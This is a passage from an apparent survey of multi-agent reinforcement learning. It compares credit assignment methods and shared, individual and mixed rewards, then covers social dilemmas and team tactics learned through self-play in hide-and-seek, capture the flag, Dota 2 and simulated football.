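| COMA | Training a critic of joint actions | Wrong wherever the critic is wrong |
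| Exact Shapley value | Up to 2ⁿ team evaluations for n agents | Can reward duplicated work |
| Dr. MAMR | Recomputing probabilities with messages deleted | Measures influence, which can be harmful |
| C3 | Several continuations for each alternative message | Unbiased only if the transcript is complete; unreliable where messages matter little |
| CCPO | One Solver-only answer per attempt | Covers only the Thinker; 0 if the Solver succeeds alone |
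| SHARP | One re-check of the answer per worker | Misses redundancy and a worker's effect on later workers |
| COSAC | Imaginary continuations, with no reward evaluations | Wrong when the fitted terms miss interactions |

How efficient C3 is depends on which resource is counted. Deshmukh and colleagues gave every method the same number of reward evaluations in their simulated game, and C3 came last at every team size, behind even the plain shared reward. Its re-runs used evaluations that the other methods used for further updates. With ten agents, it lost 0.273 of the achievable reward.

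Chen and colleagues instead counted generated text, which takes most of the compute when answers are easy to check. For each question, their two-agent team wrote two plans and four answers to each plan, then used the same eight answers to assign credit to both agents. This took 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate attempts. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the runs with the longer limit. Re-running is therefore attractive for short chains with easily checked answers, but much less so when every evaluation requires a robot trial or a judgement from another large model.

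## Shared, individual and mixed rewards compared

Credit assignment methods keep the joint reward and estimate each agent's contribution to it. A designer can instead reward each agent for its own success, or for a blend of its own results and the team's. Two experiments from 2026, one with language models and one with simulated cooks, isolate the effect of this choice by keeping the agents and the task the same and changing only how rewards are allocated.

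### The argument for a joint reward

Much of the early work on training teams of language models gave each agent its own reward, often based on its role. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards need careful design for every role and can give the agents conflicting goals. With a joint reward, the designer specifies only what the team should produce, and the agents can specialise as the task requires. The paper's method is MAGRPO, the version of GRPO from the previous section, which gives every agent the same score.

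In Liu and colleagues' coding experiment, two small models write a Python program without communicating, one writing a helper function and the other the main function. The joint reward adds up points for structure, valid syntax and tests passed, plus a bonus if the main function uses the helper properly. On problems that the researchers chose because they divide well, the trained pair passed 71.2% of the tests, and 75.0% when the agents had further turns with error messages. An untrained pair passed 40.1%, and a single fine-tuned model of roughly the pair's combined size passed 66.7%.

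The trained pairs divided the work in several ways. Sometimes the helper function solved the problem and the main function added a fallback, and sometimes the main function split the problem and passed parts to the helper. Liu and colleagues describe these arrangements as emerging under a simple joint reward. The agents did develop the division of labour themselves, but the bonus directly rewarded them for using the helper, so the cooperation was partly built into the reward.

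These results show that training on a joint reward can help, but not that it beats individual rewards, because the rival teams in the main comparison were untrained.

### Four copies of one model

In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared shared, individual and mixed rewards using teams of four identical agents, all running on the same small language model. The agents have no assigned roles, leader or fixed turn order. Each works on its own copy of the task, cannot see its teammates' reasoning, and can generate up to about 8,000 tokens.

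Agents have one tool for sending text to a teammate or the whole team, and another for opening unread messages. A notice of each new message shows the sender's name but not the contents, so agents have to decide whether to read messages as well as whether to send them. Agents get random names in every attempt, which stops them from learning a convention such as "agent 1 leads".

The joint reward is

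R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used),

where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds on half its allowance earns 0.875, and one that uses everything earns 0.75. A failed team earns 0 whatever it spent, because charging failures for tokens would reward a failing team for giving up early. Jha and colleagues also considered adding up or averaging the agents' results. A sum would make a large team worth more merely for being large, and an average would encourage every agent to solve the problem alone and then argue for its answer.

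This formula does not prevent lazy agents. An idle agent saves tokens, so its laziness hurts the team only if the task needs that agent.

Training uses GRPO, with a group of eight teams attempting the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each team's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token the team wrote. If two teams succeed at equal cost and six fail, the successful teams' tokens score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Over many comparisons, the updates to behaviour that successful and failed teams share cancel out. This replaces per-agent credit, although a useless message in a successful team is still reinforced as strongly as the decisive one.

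Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose all eight teams succeed, four using 10% of their allowance and four using 20%. Their rewards are 0.975 and 0.95, but their scores are 1 and −1. Once teams routinely succeed, the updates therefore strongly favour using less of the allowance.

In the individual-reward version, the agents have the same tools and token cost, but each earns a reward only for its own success. The algorithm compares all 32 agents that attempted the problem instead of the eight teams.

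### Pooling private numbers

In the first task, each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, and one of them has to submit all four numbers in ascending order. No agent can do this alone except by guessing. Untrained teams using the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B succeeded 1.6% of the time. After 200 training updates, Jha and colleagues tested the teams six times on each of 32 new problems.

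| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Joint reward | 93.2% |
| Imitating the successful teams | 34.9% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% |

The imitation method fine-tuned the model on everything successful teams wrote, including redundant messages, and used no data from failed teams. Its weaker result suggests that the contrast between success and failure matters, as well as good examples.

Under the joint reward, about half the teams at first had an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others exchanged direct messages. Then agents began to broadcast to everyone, often more than once. By the end, about 80% of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent, and a team used about 3% of its allowance. Early in training, teams that happened to use one broadcast per agent had a success rate 30 percentage points higher on the same problem than teams that conversed, so the updates could reinforce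 that pattern.

Whether this protocol counts as emergent depends on how much the prompt contributed. In the prompt, the designers told the agents to share their numbers and read their partners' messages, and included an example broadcast containing the number forty-two. Late in training, 23% of messages still repeated the example's closing request word for word, and forty-two was by far the most common value when agents misstated their own number. The agents each sent one broadcast before reading any messages, which nobody had specified. But the idea of broadcasting came from the designers, and training mainly made the agents carry it out reliably.

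### Why individually rewarded agents fell silent

An agent's own number helps only its teammates. Under individual reward, the tokens an agent uses to send its number are scored on that agent's own answer. Sending the number cannot improve that answer, so training does not directly reinforce sending. Under the joint reward, the same tokens score well whenever a teammate uses the number.

Late in the individual-reward run, 85% of teams had at least one agent that sent nothing. Agents increasingly read their teammates' messages first, and many then never sent their own numbers. Jha and colleagues call this a social dilemma.

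The figures fit that description. Over the last 50 updates, an agent that never sent a message gave the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, while its team succeeded 6.1 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problem. This is partly arithmetic, because if exactly one agent withholds its number, only that agent can have all four numbers.

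Agents often failed to send a message because they were interrupted, not because they had worked out that staying silent raised their reward. In the reasoning of agents that never sent a message, 47% of turns contained a plan to send the number and only 1% mentioned reward or credit. Often a teammate's notice arrived while the agent was still on its first long stretch of reasoning, and the agent turned to its inbox and did not get back to sending. Late in training, 54% of the agents interrupted in this way never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. The joint reward removed the problem by shortening the first stretch of reasoning from several hundred words to about 65, so that agents sent their numbers before any notice could reach them.

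Success under individual reward rose from 1.6% to 12.5%. The agents got better at answering when they happened to have the numbers, but not at making sure everyone had them.

### Searching a maze

In the second task, each agent can succeed alone. The four agents search separate copies of the same maze for one exit. Every junction has three onward doors, each opening onto a ten-move corridor, and the exit is at one of 27 dead ends. A full search can take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent can make within its token allowance. Agents save effort by announcing which branch they are taking and which they have found empty. The first agent to reach the exit wins the game for the team.

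Jha and colleagues used a larger model here, Qwen3-1.7B, and first trained most versions on demonstrations. They wrote a script in which four explorers claim branches, report dead ends and avoid each other's branches. They then fine-tuned the model on 512 successful runs of the script in smaller mazes. The solo agents in the table learned from matching demonstrations without messages. They score a success if any of four independent copies finds the exit.

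| Version | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Joint reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Four solo-trained agents | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Joint reward, messages, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Four solo-trained agents, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

The joint and individual rewards did equally well. Jha and colleagues explain that this task has no conflict of interest, because reports from teammates help each agent reach the exit. This seems to overlook a conflict under individual reward. The search ends when anyone reaches the exit, so at most one agent per team earns anything, and telling a teammate that a branch is empty helps a rival get there first.

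A simpler explanation is that both versions started with the same habits, learned from demonstrations. Throughout the joint-reward run, the agents kept the two message templates from the script, and almost every message was a broadcast. The tie therefore shows only that 200 updates of individual reward did not undo existing cooperation. Jha and colleagues did not train an individual-reward team without demonstrations, so we don't know whether individual reward would have produced that cooperation.

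The designers built in most of the teamwork in the maze. Reinforcement learning added about 5 points to the demonstrated policy. Without demonstrations, the joint-reward team ended up no better than four solo agents also trained without them. Almost all of the team's agents took the first door on the list. When the exit was behind that door, the team found it in 28% of training mazes, compared with 0.3% when it was behind the third.

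The 19-point drop in performance when messages were switched off also overstates their value, because the team without messages started from demonstrations of agents that relied on them. Its agents tended to crowd through the same door, whereas solo-trained agents happened to spread about evenly over the three doors. The messaging team's 9.4-point lead over four solo agents is a fairer measure, and it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

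### Larger teams, and how solid the results are

Jha and colleagues also tested the trained agents in teams of up to sixteen without further training. On the number task, the joint-reward team beat the individual-reward team by 85 points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. All versions struggled with sixteen.

Some decline is unavoidable as teams grow, because every number has to reach the agent collecting them. If each transfer works 95% of the time, all of them work 86% of the time in a team of four and 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. But even with four agents, most of the late failures came from an agent that had received every number and then copied one wrongly.

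In the maze, extra agents help even if they never communicate. The trained team beat independent searchers by 7.3 points with six agents, a significant difference, but by only 0.5 with eight, and it had no advantage with twelve. Communication there helps mainly by letting a smaller team do the work of a larger one. The drawback is that a single agent from the trained team did 8.3 points worse than an agent trained alone.

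Each version had only one training run. The six test rounds show how much a finished model's score varies between attempts, but not how much scores would vary between training runs. The 81-point gap on the number task is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run, but the single-digit differences in the maze could be.

The number task has been reproduced in part. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul trained four agents on the same task in about five hours for roughly $50. According to *TRL* (2026), a summary on the news site oaoage, success during training rose from 6.6% to 82.3% over 75 updates, and the tokens per team fell by 37.4%. The final model solved 26 of 32 new problems. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem solved 37.5% and used about thirteen times as many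 tokens. A separate run with Hugging Face's own training library reached 60.9% after 50 updates. These runs used the team reward, so the figure for individual reward still rests on one run.

### Paying only the acting chef

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, ran a similar test in the cooking game Overcooked. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates two chefs. One chef has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so the first must pass everything across to the second. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, which the chefs split equally.

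Deliveries are too rare at first for the chefs to learn from this reward alone, and chefs trained that way earned 0. Designers therefore add bonuses for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. The game's standard bonuses are 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Urgun and Gungor either split every bonus equally between the chefs or gave it all to the chef who performed the action, so the team's total bonus for each action was the same in both cases.

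With shared bonuses, the chefs earned 65.6 on average, or about three soups per episode. When the bonuses went only to the acting chef, the chefs earned 0.4, and the return fell in all five training runs.

The chefs rewarded individually delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, but none was valid, and 386 contained a single onion. The pickup bonus applies to any cooked soup, so the cook could earn it after adding one onion. The supplier received no reward for passing onions, which would explain why the second and third never arrived. The shared-reward version had the same loophole, but its chefs mostly made valid soups.

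A second test, which removed much of this ambiguity, used a better set of bonuses that a language model had found and that discouraged invalid soups. When the cook put an onion in the pot, the cook received 4.5 and the supplier 1.5. Urgun and Gungor then gave all 6 to the cook and changed nothing else. Useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the return was again 0.4.

This failure depends on the learner. Urgun and Gungor used a version of MAPPO that keeps a separate reward for each agent. If a learner instead adds all the bonuses into one joint reward, the way a designer splits them has no effect. The risk arises in the mixed case, where agents share the final reward but earn intermediate ones individually. Early in training, agents receive almost nothing but the intermediate rewards, so these determine what they learn, even though the agents would share the reward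 for a finished soup.

### How much sharing is enough

A designer can also mix rewards deliberately by giving each agent a weighted average of its own reward and the team's average reward, as OpenAI did for its Dota 2 team. Raising the weight on the team's part, w, aligns the agents' interests but adds noise from teammates' actions.

The lever problem with private rewards, in which the sighted agent pays 0.1 to help its partner win the prize of 1, shows how much weight is needed. If the sighted agent sends its message, its own reward is −0.1 and the team's average is 0.45. If it stays silent, its own reward is 0 and the team's average is 0.25. Sending is then better for it whenever

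−0.1(1 − w) + 0.45w > 0.25w,

which means w above one third. Full sharing is not necessary.

The ten agents from the previous section each add 1 or −1 to the team's total at random. If every agent learns from the team's average alone, its own choice changes its signal by 0.2, while its teammates add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. With w at one third, its own choice changes the signal by 1.4 and the noise is only 0.1. A blend can thus keep most of the clarity of an individual reward. But the right weight depends on the task. A larger private cost or a smaller benefit to the team would call for more sharing, and in most tasks the designer can't observe either directly.

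### Cooperation among agents that keep their own rewards

Sharing rewards requires someone to control the rewards of all the agents. Cars from different manufacturers, or any agents with private costs, may each pursue their own return. Researchers study this case through social dilemmas, the best known of which is the prisoner's dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two agents each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

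In real tasks, cooperation is rarely a single action. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over many steps. In one of their games, two agents collect apples, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. The agents, each learning for itself, mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when they were scarce. Researchers can sort the learned policies into cooperative and defecting ones, measure what each pairing earns, and check whether the payoffs form a social dilemma.

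#### Exchanging rewards

One remedy is to let agents reward or penalise each other. Many of these methods use incentives of a fixed size, which causes problems when the scale of the rewards changes. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. With the payoffs above, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If all the payoffs grow tenfold, the dilemma is the same, but the token must be worth at least 10.

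The method of Altmann and colleagues, DRIVE, computes the incentive from the rewards themselves.

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and returns the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

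Suppose one agent defects and earns 0, while its partner cooperates and has been averaging −3. The difference is −3, so the defector's reward becomes −3 and the cooperator's becomes 0. With this swap, cooperating is better for each agent whatever the other does. The same swap works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so DRIVE does not need tuning when the rewards change. In Altmann and colleagues' two-player test, DRIVE kept agents cooperating after such a change. Agents using LIO, an earlier method that learns its incentives, cooperated under the original payoffs but not the new ones.

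The proof concerns incentives and does not guarantee that the agents will learn to cooperate. The exchange is part of the training algorithm, so agents cannot opt out, and they must report their rewards truthfully and accept the adjustment. An owner seeking an advantage could switch the exchange off, so DRIVE moves the problem from how agents act to whether their owners are willing to adopt it.

#### Reputation

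Reputation can make cooperation benefit the cooperator without any transfer of reward. In the donation game, an agent can give up some reward to give another agent a larger benefit, so donating is always a loss within a single encounter. Suppose a donation lowers the donor's reward by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Donating then increases the donor's total reward if it earns them, on average, more than a third of an extra donation later.

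Earlier learning methods mostly fixed the rules for judging others in advance, or rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to develop these rules themselves. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before an encounter, it combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network, a form of gossip. It then chooses an action based partly on its partner's score, and afterwards updates that score from their last two encounters. The agent learns all these steps together from the game's rewards.

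Song and colleagues tested populations of ten agents on the donation game and on a game in which two agents collect coloured coins. An agent that takes a coin of the other's colour earns 1 but reduces the other's reward by 2. The researchers report that cooperation and a shared way of judging others arose together in several kinds of social network, and that the agents could adapt to partners with an existing reputation system.

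This is closer to emergent cooperation than anything a joint reward can produce, because here helping others at first lowers an agent's own reward. The agents do not develop their common standard entirely on their own, though. The designers did not specify which behaviour deserves a good score, but they pushed the agents to agree by adding a term to the training objective that penalises an agent when its scores, after gossip, differ from its neighbours' average.

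## Team tactics learned in games against opponents

When two learning teams play each other, each team's task gets harder as the other improves, whereas a task like pooling four numbers stays equally hard. Games between learning teams have produced the most elaborate unprogrammed teamwork, and the best-known examples date from 2018 to 2021.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag, in which two teams try to steal the flag from each other's base. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which played Dota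 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy each other's base. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained simulated humanoids at DeepMind to play two-a-side football.

All four projects used self-play, which in games between teams means training against copies of oneself or against other agents that are still learning.

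| | Hide-and-seek | Capture the flag | OpenAI Five | Humanoid football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players per team | 1 to 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Reward | +1 or −1 for the whole team at every step | Points for 13 game events, weighted differently for each agent | A blend of individual and team rewards | Goals, plus rewards for running to the ball and moving it towards the goal |
| What the critic received | The full state | The agent's own history | The same as the actor | The agent's own history |
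| What each agent observed | Objects and players in its field of view | Its own screen image | About 16,000 values, nearly identical across the team | The ball, the goals and the other players' positions |
| Amount of play | 380 million episodes before the fifth tactic appeared | 450,000 five-minute games per agent | 180 days of training, spread over ten months | 80 billion steps in six weeks |

Only the hide-and-seek agents were trained with a critic that had information the actors lacked, so learned teamwork does not require a centralised critic. OpenAI Five's execution is not quite decentralised, because the five copies of its network pool part of their processed observations at every step.

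### Hide-and-seek

The hiders earn 1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents can move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. During the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

Baker and colleagues observed six stages.

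1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and hid inside.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers dragged ramps to these shelters and jumped in.
4. Some 10 million episodes later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because an agent could push itself along while holding the box it stood on.
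6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

Giving the critic access to the full state made a large difference. With the same amount of computation, teams whose critic received only what the agent could see never got past the third stage. This is stronger evidence for central information than most benchmarks provide. The equal-gradient proof covers only critics that are already accurate, and a hider's expected reward depends heavily on seekers it cannot see, so a critic without that information has much more difficulty learning accurate values.

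The hiders also divided the work, with each often carrying its own box to the building site. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains were much smaller than the increase in team size, but there were only three to nine boxes in play, which limited how much extra hiders could add.

All six stages also appeared when Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker. The sequence is therefore evidence that competition can teach tool use, and it doesn't depend on collaboration. Teammates mattered more in a version without walls, where single hiders learned only to run away and use boxes as moving shields, while training with teams of up to three reached the fourth stage. This is probably because a shelter in the open needs more boxes than one built against a wall.

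The clearest teamwork came in a variant where three hiders had to protect food from two seekers. During the preparation phase, two hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box to trap the seekers without blocking its teammates' way out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### Opponents as a source of new tasks

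*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) introduces the term *autocurriculum* for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. In a fixed task, an agent that has found a decent policy has to find a better one through random exploration. If its opponents change, the old policy starts to lose and ordinary learning moves the agent away from it. In hide-and-seek, for example, seekers gain nothing from moving a ramp until the hiders build shelters, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until the seekers use them.

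The same work distinguishes between challenges posed by rivals and those that arise within a group, such as poor coordination. The two are linked in a team game, because poor coordination does more harm against a stronger opponent. Two hiders who go for the same box might still succeed against slow seekers, but not against fast ones.

Opponents can keep changing without improving. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), an earlier football study whose players had much simpler bodies, compared three of its strongest teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. A learner that only tried to beat its latest opponent could therefore go from A to C to B and back to A without improving overall.

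Training against a variety of opponents reduces this risk. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older versions. The DeepMind projects trained populations of agents that played one another.

The game must also allow new tactics. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the number and shapes of the boxes and everyone's starting positions, tactics in one-on-one hide-and-seek stopped developing after two stages.

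### Capture the flag

The capture-the-flag agents played on a new random map in every game and could not communicate outside the game. Each learned independently from its own screen, without a joint reward. The designers listed 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base) and a teammate capturing the flag, and decided whether each was good or bad. An evolutionary process adjusted how much each event was worth.

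1. Thirty agents start with different weights on the events, and each learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its own weighted points.
2. The system picks four agents of similar skill for each game and divides them into two teams.
3. From time to time, it compares an agent with another from the population. If the agent is too likely to lose, it copies the other's network and weights, with small random changes to some of the weights.

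Because winning agents get copied, the reward weights drift towards values that produce winning teams. Early in training, the reward for picking up the flag was large. It later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled.

Jaderberg and colleagues used software to sort the agents' play into 32 recurring patterns. These included waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear and following a teammate who was carrying it. Following the carrier became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Nobody programmed the agents to defend their home base, but they did so more often near the end of training, as their own rewards came to penalise conceding more heavily.

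In a tournament with 40 human players, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents had better aim, hitting with 80% of their tags compared with 48% for humans, but they still won more often than humans even with their accuracy reduced to about the human level.

Humans beat a pair of agents only when teamed with another agent, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. But a strong player improves a team's chances even if it ignores its teammate, so the result is weak evidence of cooperation.

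Two professional game testers also tried to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On one complex map, they won consistently after six hours of practice by drawing the routes the agents kept using and coordinating by voice to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the agents' skill carried over to the new maps, and the testers won only 25% of the time.

Opponents may not have been necessary for some of the coordination. In a version of the game without them, two copies of the trained agent brought home an average of 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the game's scripted players. Agents trained only on that version brought home 44. (A team of better navigators would also score more, so the test doesn't measure coordination alone.)

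### OpenAI Five and team spirit

Dota 2 games last about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five makes around 20,000 decisions in each. Berner and colleagues therefore rewarded many intermediate results. Some rewards went to a single hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold gained and −1 for dying. Others went to every hero on the team, such as 5 for winning and 2.25 to 4.5 for destroying a tower. To make the rewards sum to zero, the system subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's.

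The researchers then mixed individual and team rewards by the weighted average described in the previous section, and called the weight on the team's part *team spirit*, τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Here ρᵢ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the five heroes' average reward, and rᵢ is the reward the hero learns from. If one hero gains 100 gold and nothing else happens, its own reward is 0.6 and the team average is 0.12. Leaving out the other adjustments, the rewards are as follows.

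| Team spirit τ | Hero that gained the gold | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.456 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The total is 0.6 in every row, so τ affects only who receives the reward. A high τ makes it worthwhile for a hero to leave gold for a teammate, but also makes the reward signal noisier. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 over the ten-month project. A second run, called Rerun, started with the final version of the game and the code. In that run, τ rose from 0.3 to 0.8, starting on about day 13.

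Tests of different values of τ covered only early training. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, the version that beat the world champions scores 254, and a gap of about 8 points means the stronger side wins 80% of games. Agents reached low ratings fastest with τ = 0, but reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest with τ = 0.5. The researchers expected full sharing (τ = 1) to be best later in training but did not test this. Rerun's τ never exceeded 0.8, and it still won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, so play at this level does not require full sharing.

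Early on, the agents favoured large group fights, which either won games quickly or left the team far behind. Later they avoided fights when they were losing and gave more of the resources to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They also moved heroes around the map much more than humans do.

At one stage, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together in one lane, the path between the two bases, which left the resources in the other two lanes uncollected. The designers assigned lanes and penalised heroes that left them, but a later test found that this had made little difference. The designers used fixed rules for which items to buy, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and the movements of the courier that delivers items. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

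In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although human players abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

### Football with simulated bodies

The simulated football players in Liu and colleagues' 2021 project each had 56 joints to control, so they had to learn basic movement before learning to play. They first learned to imitate 105 minutes of motion-capture recordings of human players. They then practised four drills alone: following a target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target. In the last stage, populations of 16 players competed in matches, while the training objective kept their movements close to those learned in the drills. Each team had two copies of the same player.

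Both teammates first learned to chase the ball, often crowding around it. After about a day of training, they began to divide the work. By the end, more than 85% of the time that a team had anyone near the ball, it had only one player there, and the teammate often ran up the pitch anticipating a pass. About 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres. None of the rewards were for passing or good positioning.

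One test of whether the players responded to one another measured how much a player's choice of action changed when one object in the scene was moved to a random place. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate, but by the end of training it had less than 5 times as much. A second test put the ball deep in a player's own half with a teammate on one wing. The player kicked towards the teammate's side 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it ignored the teammate. The players had therefore learned to take account of each other, but their passing was far from reliable.

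Adding rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out across the pitch made the players slightly worse overall. The ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Liu and colleagues blame conflicts between the rewards, and suspect that a population of 16 was too small to tune so many reward weights.

### Robot teams since 2025

More recent projects have tried to move this kind of play onto physical robots. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained four-legged robots in basic skills, then used MAPPO to train a higher-level policy that makes strategic decisions using those skills. The teams trained through fictitious self-play, against a mixture of earlier versions of themselves. Passing, interception and role changes emerged during training.

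The robots then played matches against one another and with humans on indoor and outdoor courts, each relying on its own sensors and position estimate. Execution was therefore literally decentralised, and the matches are the most direct evidence so far that tactics learned against simulated opponents can work on hardware.

Drone volleyball is less advanced. *VolleyBots* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing learning algorithms struggled on tasks that combined flight control with strategy, although one policy trained entirely in simulation did run on real drones. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports three-a-side play in simulation, but describes the method as not yet good enough to run the full game on real drones. Its physical tests covered individual skills, such as serving and repeatedly bouncing a ball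 on a badminton racket fixed to the drone, while a motion-capture system tracked the drone and ball.

*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) presents a physical game for several robot teams but still calls real-world examples of such play elusive. That seems too strong given the football matches, though the drone results support its explanation that differences between the simulator and reality matter more as the number of robots grows.

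### When the result is the only reward

Teamwork that nobody programmed may still depend on rewards for intermediate steps. A direct test is to remove those rewards and see whether the teamwork still appears. Three of the four projects ran a version of this test, and hide-and-seek used only the outcome reward from the start, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area.

| Game | Reward for the result only | What the teams learned |
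|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Hidden or seen, at every step | All six stages |
| Capture the flag | Win, draw or loss, at the end | Nothing |
| Dota 2 | Win or loss, at the end | Enough to beat a scripted team consistently, but much more slowly than with the full rewards |
| Humanoid football (drills kept) | Goals scored and conceded | To score, but not to get up after falling |

Hide-and-seek succeeds largely because its rewards are frequent. After the preparation phase, each team receives 144 signals per episode indicating whether its current situation is good. In capture the flag, teams receive the result once in 4,500 steps.

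The failure in capture the flag may also have a simpler cause than the difficulty of learning teamwork. The agents multiplied later rewards by 0.99 per step and took 15 steps per second, so a victory one minute away counted for only about 0.01% of its value. In the Dota 2 test, Berner and colleagues raised this discount factor to 0.99996. At 7.5 steps per second, a victory one minute away kept about 98% of its value.

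The Dota 2 test is the best evidence from these projects that a joint reward for the final result can produce collaboration. The team played poorly at the start of games but learned to coordinate its fights later on. It still relied on the scripted items and courier, and on heroes that shared almost everything they saw.

In football, the designers mainly used drills to build in movement, and teamwork emerged. In two of the three runs without the drills, players learned to cross the pitch by rolling on the ground. In the third, they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. None of the drills involved a teammate, so competition seems to have taught the players to pass and spread out, but only once they could run and kick.

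The hide-and-seek agents received no demonstrations, drills or rewards for using tools, but the game's designers influenced the result through the rules. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own locks instead of team locks, or changed the minimum number of long boxes, the agents sometimes needed far more training to learn the same tactics.

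## Structure added by designers: roles, messages, shaped rewards and coordinators

Designers of cooperative teams often add much more structure than the footballers' drills provide. They make agents share a network, give them roles or message channels, reward them for intermediate steps, or put one agent in charge of the others. Researchers measure how much an addition contributes with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes it and records the drop in performance.

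### Shared weights and agent identities

In many teams, every agent runs a copy of the same neural network, an approach called parameter sharing or weight sharing. With ten agents, each time step gives the network ten examples to learn from, and whatever it learns from one agent's experience is immediately available to the other nine.

The drawback is that agents with identical networks and identical inputs have the same action probabilities. Suppose two robots see the same scene, and the team earns 1 if they go through different doors and 0 if they choose the same one. A deterministic shared policy always earns 0. The best shared policy chooses between the doors at random and earns 0.5 on average. With four robots and four doors, random choices cover all the doors only 4!/4⁴ = 9.4% of the time. More training does not help, because every update changes all the robots in the same way.

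The usual remedy is to add each agent's number to its input. One network can then compute a different policy for each number, and the two robots can earn a reward of 1. Some methods go further and give each agent a few layers of its own, or switch off a different part of the shared network for each agent.

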